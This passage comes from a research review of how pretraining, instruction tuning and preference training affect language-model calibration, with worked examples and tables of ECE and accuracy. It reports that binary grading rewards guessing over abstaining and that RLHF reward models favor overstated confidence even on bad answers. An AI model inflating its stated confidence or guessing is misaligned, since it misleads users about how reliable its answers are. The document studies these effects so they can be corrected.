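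The result for direct answers from base models is the strongest evidence, because widespread miscalibration there would have contradicted the conjecture. The other two predictions are only that calibration can fail, so a well-calibrated post-trained model would not have counted against the theory.

The argument also depends on which text the loss covers. Log loss favors probabilities that match the training text, including its mistakes. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that predicts their text well will give the misconception a high probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes log loss, but Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples are not a sample of the trivia questions in the test. This may explain why the share of its confident answers that were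 wrong roughly doubled during that stage.

Log loss favors calibration only while the loss on new data is falling. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were trained on log loss and still became overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between such classifiers and language models to how developers decide when to stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate improves.

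### Why rewarding right answers does not favor calibration

Reinforcement learning replaces log loss with an average reward. If a model gives answer y a probability π(y), and r(y) is the chance that y is right, the average reward is

J = Σ π(y) × r(y), summed over all answers.

J is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from a worse answer to a better one raises J by the same amount no matter how many points have already moved. J is therefore highest when all the probability is on the best answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves this for the choice of a single token.

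Suppose a set of questions look alike to a model, and each has two candidate answers. The first answer is right on 60% of the questions, and the second is right on the other 40%. The table shows how accuracy and log loss depend on the probability the model gives to the first answer.

| Probability of the first answer | Average accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.673 |
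| 80% | 56% | 0.778 |
| 95% | 59% | 1.229 |
| 100% | 60% | infinite |

When a question has two possible answers, with 60% and 40% chances of being correct, a model that samples them in proportion to those chances is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always gives the more likely answer is right 60% of the time, but its samples always agree, so its sampling confidence is 100% and its overconfidence gap is 40 points. Training on correctness alone favors the second model.

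In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to RLVR on a single question, where every response is either right or wrong. Their proof shows that any mixture of correct responses is optimal, which is weaker than their stated claim that any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response. An optimal model can therefore reach the same right answer by many lines of reasoning, and even 100% confidence in that answer is then justified. But Ma and colleagues argue that near-certainty learned on the training questions carries over to similar new ones, where the same answer may be wrong.

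*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes how idealized training moves toward the best possible probabilities. It finds that better-rewarded outcomes crowd out the others even with exact gradients and no sampling noise. In the two-answer example, if the first answer has probability p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) grows at a rate of 0.4 × p × (1 − p). This rate is positive at every p between 0 and 1, so training never settles at 60%. But the rate falls fivefold as p rises from 60% to 95%, so a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of certainty.

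Training can favor a worse answer for a while. In an example in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the best answer earns a reward of 1, another earns slightly less, and many others earn nothing. The starting model gives the second-best answer twice the probability of the best one. Because each update is weighted by an answer's current probability, the second-best answer's lead grows at first as probability moves away from the answers that earn nothing. The average reward rises throughout this phase, so a rising reward doesn't guarantee that the model is becoming more confident in the best answer.

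Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which weakens these effects. With a penalty of strength β, the best probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). If the model in the two-answer example starts at 60% and 40%, a β of 1 raises the first answer only to 65%, but a β of 0.1 raises it to 92%. Some developers use no penalty, and Ma and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

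DPO has a penalty of this kind built in, but it can still turn a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose annotators prefer the first of two answers in 60% of comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about 58. If the model initially gave the first answer 60% of the two answers' combined probability, it would then give it 99%.

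This result depends on the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a set of samples according to the best one in it. If several answers are equally likely to be right, the best policy spreads probability evenly over them. In the 60% and 40% example, a model that earns a reward when at least one of two samples is right does best at exactly 60% and 40%, where it succeeds 76% of the time. This match holds only for pairs. With sets of five samples, the best probability for the first answer is about 53%, so such rewards preserve variety but don't generally produce calibration.

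### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Rewarding only right answers also means that a model never scores better on average by saying "I don't know" than by guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the same point about the standard reward in RLVR.

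Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained false statements.

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question, give one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the answer's probability of being right exceeds t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

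*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, tests how grading affects a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The test used 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA. Net score is again the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

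| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check improved every model's net score but lowered its accuracy. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would reject the more reliable one each time. The experiment does not show how often developers choose this way.

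When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Right-or-wrong grading encourages the model to answer, but the grade doesn't depend on how accurately the model states its chance of being right.

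### Why calibrated base models make errors on rare facts

Calibration has a cost of its own for base models. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot work out such a fact if its training text does not contain it. They proved that, with high probability,

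rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two correction terms.

The correction terms are small when the training set is large and when false statements of this kind greatly outnumber true ones.

The proof uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then roughly 20% of the facts in future text will be missing from the sample. A model whose probabilities match the text must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to facts that were not in the sample. It cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

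Kalai and Vempala assumed ideal conditions: the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one fact, the model writes without a prompt, and no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive prompts and can abstain. For birthdays, if 20% of the training examples are facts that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples must give wrong answers at least 18% of the time.

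The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, or on arithmetic and other rule-based matters. Yet models invent references to articles, even though most articles are mentioned in many places online. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

A model can avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that combines a database of known answers with a calculator and makes no errors because it responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

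By the theorem, a model that avoids these errors must be miscalibrated, so the *Nature* article states that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. But calibration here means that the model's probabilities match the training text, not that its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the training text gives a birthday for each of 100 people, and a model gives the correct date for 80 of them and abstains on the other 20. It is miscalibrated as a predictor of the text, which gives a date for all 100. If its confidence in each of those 80 dates is 100%, its ECE on the answers it gives is zero.

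The theorem therefore does not justify overconfidence. Kalai and Vempala present GPT-4's two reliability diagrams as an example of post-training that reduces false statements but worsens calibration, though they note that the diagrams measure calibration on multiple-choice questions. The theorem does not imply that a model must become overconfident on such questions to make fewer errors.

### What the theory leaves open

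None of these results rules out calibration after reinforcement learning, as Nakkiran and colleagues say explicitly of their own theory. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a classifier trained by reinforcement learning that outputs a full set of probabilities and receives a reward based on their log score. Its best policy is to output the true probabilities, as in ordinary training on log loss. A reward can thus favor calibration if it is a proper scoring rule, although for an overconfident model the updates that improve calibration may conflict with those that improve accuracy.

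Factors other than the objective also influence a model's confidence. GRPO can introduce a bias through the way it normalizes rewards within each group of answers. In distillation, a student can match its teacher's probabilities closely and still be overconfident if the teacher had information that the student lacks. For most of these effects, the theory gives only a direction, so the size of the change in a real training run has to be measured experimentally.

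The theory is least informative about verbalized confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues do not study. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the number a writer would put in a sentence such as "I'm 90% sure". That number reflects the writer's confidence, which need not match how often the model is right. A reward for correctness does not depend on the stated number, so a right answer earns the same reward whether the model adds "95% sure" or "60% sure". Any change in verbalized confidence during such training must therefore come from something else, such as a side effect of learning to answer better.

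## Controlled experiments on pretraining, data mixture and data order

In theory, pretraining should produce fairly well-calibrated probabilities. To test how calibration depends on model size, training data or training length, researchers need models that differ in only one of these. Such models are expensive to train, so most of the evidence comes from a few public model families.

### Model size and length of training

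The pretraining half of a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues is an early systematic test. They used Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They compared the eight sizes, then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through a series of Pythia's many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

The models predicted the next token at a random point in a held-out text, predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answered MMLU questions after seeing five examples.

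| Task | Effect of a larger model | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | ECE below 0.1 at every size, with little difference between sizes | Accuracy and ECE improved early, then ECE leveled off while accuracy kept rising |
| Wikipedia names | Accuracy and ECE both improved clearly | Both improved, from almost zero accuracy in the first thousand steps |
| MMLU | Accuracy stayed just above chance while ECE fell steadily | Accuracy barely grew while ECE fell, except at the last checkpoint |

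The text prediction result shows that a model can be well calibrated long before it is accurate. A model that has learned only how common each word is might give "the" a probability of 5% and be right 5% of the time. Further training makes its predictions more accurate, but its ECE is already low and can't improve much.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rise in ECE at the last MMLU checkpoint may reflect overfitting, where a model fits its training text at the expense of new text. But a rise at one checkpoint of one model could also be noise. They also repeated the size comparison on four other model families. ECE fell steadily with size for OPT, Llama 2 and FLAN-T5, but not for the original LLaMA.

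### Why a model near chance can become better calibrated

Suppose a model answers 26% of four-option questions correctly, and its confidence is 45% on every question. Its ECE is 0.19. If its confidence falls to 30% on every question with the same accuracy, its ECE falls to 0.04 and its Brier score improves from 0.229 to 0.194. Its AUROC stays at 0.5.

Pythia's confidence on MMLU covered a narrower and lower range in larger models. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more aware of what they can't do. A simpler possibility is that small models favor one answer letter whatever the question, and larger ones do so less. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would help to decide between these explanations because it would be above 0.5 if a model's confidence tended to be higher on the questions it answered correctly.

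Verbalized confidence can become better calibrated with size for the opposite reason. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task it tested. Larger models had a lower ECE only because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence. The improvement also depended on the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions of the ARC benchmark, almost no correction, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

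More accurate base models were no better calibrated on Nakkiran and colleagues' open-ended questions, and larger models are only slightly better calibrated on long generated text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain a base model is at each step of its own writing with its average log loss on real text. For a calibrated model, the two are equal. The difference shrinks very slowly as models grow. At a scaling exponent of −0.10, reducing it tenfold takes a ten-billionfold increase in scale. Pythia's low ECE on text prediction is consistent with this result, because Pythia predicted single tokens in human-written text, whereas a model writing at length has to build on its own earlier errors.

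### Newer checkpoints

Pythia's models are weak by current standards. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested pretraining checkpoints of three stronger open models: Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. Between 10% of the way through pretraining and the end, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 51.9% to 65.6% for Olmo 3 7B and from 62.7% to 77.7% for Olmo 3 32B.

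To measure confidence, Wang and colleagues searched for ten likely answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and added up the probabilities in the top group. Over the later checkpoints, ECE averaged between 0.02 and 0.07 for every model on both TriviaQA and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Late in pretraining, current base models can therefore be well calibrated on questions they often answer correctly. But the study averages ECE over checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved or worsened as accuracy rose.

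Wang and colleagues examined whether a model's confidence follows changes in what it knows. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 226. Across the three models and two datasets, confidence on such questions was higher at the checkpoint that answered correctly only 63% to 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. This calculation gives gains and losses equal weight.

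ECE can be low even when confidences don't reflect what a model has recently learned. Wang and colleagues attached an earlier checkpoint's confidences, unchanged, to the answers of later Olmo 3 7B checkpoints. On TriviaQA, the borrowed confidences had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.069 for the later checkpoints' own confidences. However, they had a worse Brier score (0.161 against 0.140) and a lower AUROC (0.832 against 0.884). Much of a model's good calibration may come from recognizing which questions are generally hard, since these change little during training.

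### Data mixture

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* suggests that changes in training data help explain why calibration improves faster with size in recent model families. One such change is that many developers now end pretraining with higher-quality, less varied text. However, three of the four families in the study have undisclosed training details, and the paper calls for experiments that control the data mixture.

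In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, a mental health study, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked people and language models to rate the distress in 1,198 Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate or worse. An exploratory appendix describes a small experiment on models from DataDecide, a collection that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on different data mixtures. The experiment compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full mixture with versions trained without code, without math and code, without Reddit, and without FLAN, a collection of instruction-style examples.

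Aquilina and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how well a model uses the severity scale. They did not measure ECE or record any model's confidence. Their main measure is macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score for each of the three ratings, then averages the three scores. The accuracy column below is calculated from their F1 scores and rating shares.

| Pretraining data | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Rated none | Rated mild | Rated moderate or worse |
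|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.316 | about 35% | 39% | 51% | 10% |
| No code | 0.145 | about 24% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| No math or code | 0.125 | about 23% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No Reddit | 0.187 | about 37% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| No FLAN | 0.262 | about 37% | 14% | 84% | 0% |
| *Human ratings* | | | 23% | 37% | 40% |

Removing any of these sources lowered F1, and removing code lowered it most. But the versions without Reddit or FLAN were slightly more accurate than the full model. None of the five models was more accurate than rating every post "mild", which would be right 37% of the time. The larger open models in the main study tended to overestimate distress, while all five small ones rarely gave the most severe rating, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the bias it was meant to help explain. But it suggests that the data mixture can strongly affect which answers a weak model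 tends to give.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) did measure ECE. It trained models on text from artificial grammars, with or without labels describing each document. ECE fell during training in both cases, and the labels made no significant difference to ECE or to the loss on test text. The comparison is well controlled, but artificial grammars contain no facts, so it doesn't test calibration on factual questions.

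### Repeated data

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that loss on held-out text reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while loss on the training text kept falling. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once held-out loss is rising.

Accuracy can keep improving after held-out loss begins to rise. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained an ordinary 1-billion-parameter language model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After the loss began to rise, the model assigned lower probabilities to both the right and wrong options on multiple-choice tests. But the wrong options' log probabilities fell more on average, so the gap between right and wrong kept widening. Accuracy depends only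 on which option has the highest probability, so a wider gap can raise it even while the loss gets worse.

Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some pieces of text. They did not measure calibration, and the widening gap could accompany either better or worse calibration. With two options, a gap of 1 nat corresponds to 73% confidence and a gap of 2 nats to 88%. If accuracy rose from 65% to 70% as the gap widened from 1 nat to 2, overconfidence would grow from 8 to 18 percentage points, but if accuracy rose to 85%, overconfidence would shrink to 3 points.

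The same study compared training text of low, medium and high quality. Benchmark scores improved with quality, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest held-out loss. Ni and colleagues again offer overconfidence as the explanation. But the held-out text came from a different collection than the training text, so the medium-quality text may simply have resembled it more.

Other experiments differ on whether accuracy falls when held-out loss rises. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) continued pretraining an existing model on a limited set of math text for up to 180 epochs. Accuracy improved at first, then declined as held-out loss began to rise. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on a small, repeated set of worked solutions and found that accuracy kept rising along with held-out loss. Part of that gain may have come from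 the model finishing more of its responses, since it completed 24% of them after one epoch and 89% after 32. Neither experiment shows how calibration changed, because held-out loss can rise from overconfidence or from worse predictions.

### Data order

A curriculum presents training examples in a chosen order, such as from easy to hard. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models from three families on the same 20,000 math problems in different orders. Because this experiment used fine-tuning, its results may not apply to pretraining.

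For Llama 3.1 8B, they also measured how each order affected the model's internal confidence. They used several measures, both to sort the training problems and to test the finished model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, so lower perplexity means higher confidence. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens, so higher entropy means lower confidence. The logit gap is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the second most likely.

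The accuracies below are averages over five math benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. Training on the shuffled problems gave 50.5%.

| Measure used to sort the problems | Accuracy, lowest values first | Accuracy, highest values first | Confidence after training on lowest values first, compared with highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole response | 52.5% | 48.4% | Higher (lower perplexity) |
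| Token-level perplexity | 51.5% | 52.2% | Higher (lower perplexity) |
| Logit gap | 51.7% | 52.2% | Lower (smaller gap) |
| Entropy of the whole response | 52.2% | 50.0% | Lower (higher entropy) |

Data order changed internal confidence in every case, but most accuracy differences were small. Each benchmark had 512 problems, so sampling error alone is about one point on these averages. The clearest accuracy difference was four points, for whole-response perplexity, and the more accurate model there was also more confident. For whole-response entropy, the more accurate model was less confident.

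Jia and colleagues conclude that a forward curriculum produces more cautious models. The logit gap and entropy results fit this conclusion, but the perplexity results suggest the opposite. The meaning of "forward" also depends on the measure, because sorting from low to high perplexity starts with the problems that are easiest for the model, while sorting from low to high logit gap starts with those on which it is least confident.

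The accuracy scores and confidence measures do not measure calibration. Jia and colleagues averaged confidence over all the problems in a sample and never compared it with whether the answers were correct. Higher confidence could improve calibration if the model had been underconfident, or worsen it if the model had been overconfident. The comparison is feasible, since *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports both accuracy and ECE for small image and text classifiers trained with and without a curriculum.

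### The missing experiment

Controlled studies that change a language model's pretraining data and report both accuracy and calibration appear to be rare. A direct test would train copies of one model on equal numbers of tokens, changing only the data mixture, the number of repetitions or the data order. Each condition would need several random seeds, because a small difference in ECE between two single runs could be due to chance.

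Researchers would measure accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC at a series of checkpoints, using questions that the model answers well above chance. They would repeat the comparison on questions that all versions got right or all got wrong, and again after fitting a temperature to each version.

The same models could also be tested on plain text prediction. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model fixed and fits a correction using only the model's predicted probabilities. If the correction lowers log loss on new text by 0.02 nats, the model's calibration error is at least 0.02 nats. A small improvement doesn't prove that the error is small, since a better correction might exist.

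Part of this work requires no new training, because the DataDecide models already differ in their data mixtures and the Pythia and Olmo checkpoints cover the course of pretraining. Giving each DataDecide model the same instruction tuning would show whether differences from pretraining remain after later stages of training.

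## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning and preference training cost far less than pretraining, so university groups can repeat them on the same base model while changing one thing, such as the set of examples. Most of these experiments find that general instruction tuning worsens calibration. The size of the effect depends heavily on the training data, and whether preference training improves or worsens calibration depends on which confidence signal researchers measure.

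### Instruction tuning tested in many languages

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on three sets of instructions: the synthetic sets Alpaca and OpenHermes, and the mixture behind Tülu 3. (A different Huang led the Tülu 3 comparison described earlier.) The main test was GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages. To measure confidence, they computed each option's perplexity and converted the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

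The table gives averages over the languages. The last two columns are for models tuned with label smoothing, explained below.

| Model | Instruction set | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | none (base) | 32.6% | 0.051 | | |
| | Alpaca | 37.0% | 0.242 | 36.8% | 0.170 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.317 | 37.0% | 0.044 |
| | Tülu 3 mixture | 35.9% | 0.185 | 36.0% | 0.043 |
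| Mistral-7B | none (base) | 35.4% | 0.041 | | |
| | Alpaca | 34.8% | 0.192 | 35.5% | 0.159 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.053 | 37.4% | 0.043 |
| | Tülu 3 mixture | 39.1% | 0.066 | 39.4% | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none (base) | 43.1% | 0.023 | | |
| | Alpaca | 44.0% | 0.162 | 44.1% | 0.131 |
| | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.071 | 43.8% | 0.032 |
| | Tülu 3 mixture | 44.0% | 0.073 | 44.1% | 0.038 |

Without smoothing, ECE rose in all nine cases, while changes in accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +4.6 points. ECE rose most for Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes. If that model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence after tuning was about 69%. The base model's was at most 38%, so confidence rose by at least 31 points while accuracy rose by less than five.

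Confidence also rose in languages that the tuning data did not cover. The data contains no Yoruba, yet the models became more confident on Yoruba questions while their accuracy stayed the same. Results were similar for Amharic, which, like Yoruba, has little text online. Tuning on OpenHermes raised Gemma2-2B's accuracy on Amharic questions from 26.8% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%, and raised its ECE from 0.071 to 0.187.

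Huang and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as consistent across languages, but Llama-3.1-8B's ECE in Amharic fell slightly, from 0.055 to 0.047, after training on the Tülu 3 mixture. The damage was also not always worst in the languages with the least training text. Gemma2-2B's ECE in English rose from 0.032 to 0.311 after training on OpenHermes, a larger increase than in Amharic, although its English accuracy also improved by seven points.

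A larger exception appears on the second test, MMLU-ProX, which has questions with up to ten options in 29 languages. Mistral-7B's average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and to 0.129 with the Tülu 3 mixture, though it rose to 0.197 with Alpaca. The improvement may be an error in the averages, because it is inconsistent with the results for individual languages. In English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, the base model's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.05, far below 0.150, and OpenHermes raised it to about 0.06 in all five.

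### Label smoothing

In ordinary instruction tuning, the target at each position is 100% probability on the example's token and zero on every other. The loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that token approaches 100%, so training keeps pushing the token's logit further above the rest.

Label smoothing changes the target. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the token in the example gets a target of 1 − β + β/K, and every other token gets β/K. At β = 0.1, the example's token has a target of just over 90%, and the remaining tokens share the rest equally. The loss becomes

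smoothed loss = (1 − β) × log loss − (β/K) × Σ ln p(k), summed over all K tokens.

The second term grows as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero, so very large gaps between logits now add more to the loss than they remove.

The smoothed loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. If a token follows 70% of the time, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 63%. Smoothing therefore pushes the model toward underconfidence, which improves calibration only if it roughly offsets the overconfidence that tuning would otherwise cause.

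With β = 0.1, smoothing lowered average ECE on GlobalMMLU in all nine cases and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points. For Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes, it reduced ECE from 0.317 to 0.044, slightly better than the base model. The reduction was much smaller with Alpaca, between 17% and 30%.

In some languages, smoothing made calibration worse. When Huang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, the model's ECE in Amharic rose from 0.144 without smoothing to 0.204 at β = 0.1 and 0.321 at β = 0.2. In English, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the same model's accuracy from 55.1% to 46.9%.

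An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), also found settings in which label smoothing had much less effect. The study relates a model's ability to become overconfident to the sizes of its vocabulary and internal representations.

Temperature scaling is an alternative to label smoothing, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes it as often more effective. But it would ideally use test questions in each language, whereas smoothing needs only the instruction data. The multilingual study fitted no temperatures and reported no AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the miscalibration rescaling would have corrected.

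### The choice of examples and the length of tuning

In the alignment half of their 2023 study, Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to vary the instruction data. They tuned LLaMA-7B for three passes on equal amounts of Alpaca and the volunteer-written OpenAssistant Conversations, then repeated their pretraining tests: text prediction, Wikipedia names and MMLU.

Tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, while accuracy generally stayed about the same. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to grow with each training pass. On MMLU, the model tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, perhaps because it had learned to follow the test's instructions, but its calibration then quickly got worse.

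Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the data is. Alpaca was generated from only 175 seed tasks, and its responses cluster tightly by meaning, whereas OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in style and authorship. The later multilingual results suggest that synthetic data doesn't inherently harm calibration. OpenHermes is also synthetic, yet it raised ECE far less than Alpaca did for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

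They also compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of rank 8 hold only 65,536 between them. A correction this small has less room to distort what the base model learned. Models tuned with LoRA were better calibrated on all three tasks, and further passes often changed their ECE by only about 0.001.

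Longer fine-tuning does not always worsen calibration, however. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of three datasets, six models and twelve confidence scores. Calibration worsened between the first and last epoch in 110 of them, and only two of those changes were statistically significant. The score that looked best calibrated also changed with the number of epochs. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning harms calibration therefore has to specify the confidence score and when training stopped.

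Supervised training can even repair calibration if its examples resemble the test. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same material from seven benchmarks. The material included yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was correct. They measured confidence on classification tasks as the probability of the chosen label, and on mathematics and trivia as the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answer.

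| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved all three measures. The higher AUROC shows that it did more than lower the model's confidence. The improvement fits the theory, because the training examples came from the same tasks as the test. A general instruction set like Alpaca contains little evidence about how often the model being tuned is wrong.

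The source of the training answers also affected accuracy. For mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues used correct solutions that the model itself had written. Accuracy on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 92.5% to 94.6%. When they trained on the dataset's original solutions instead, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

DPO also lowered ECE by 4.6 points, but if the model was overconfident throughout, about two-thirds of that drop came from its 3.1-point gain in accuracy. The model's discrimination got worse, most of all on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by a point but AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, a drop that rescaling could not reverse.

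### Reward models that favor stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suspected that RLHF reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not they are good.

The first experiment used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, to compare models before and after preference training. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The models without preference training used a wide range of ratings, while those trained with DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF) mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

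A direct test of the reward models used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Each response was given a confidence rating, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was bad. When the worse response had the high rating and the better response the low one, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often than they did without ratings.

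This is good evidence of a bias toward high numbers, but it doesn't establish a general bias toward confident phrasing such as "certainly" or "without doubt", because the test varied only the number.

Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on responses with added ratings, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the response, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average m of recent rewards. If the model stated a confidence s between 0 and 1, training uses

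adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average reward is 0. A reward of 1 becomes 1.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. A reward of −1 becomes −1.8 at 90% and −0.2 at 10%. High confidence therefore increases the reward only for responses that score above average.

Neither correction requires known answers, which makes both easy to apply, but they use the reward model's preferences as a substitute for correctness. The PPO-C formula is also linear in s, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model maximizes its expected adjusted reward by stating 100% confidence when an answer's expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below average. If PPO-C lowers ECE, it does so because training stops well short of this optimum.

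In the experiment's control, the training prompts ask for confidence but the reward model is the original one. The table gives results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA without writing out its reasoning. Mean confidence is again calculated as accuracy plus ECE, so it may be somewhat too high.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.589 |
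| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.582 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 100% | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.557 |
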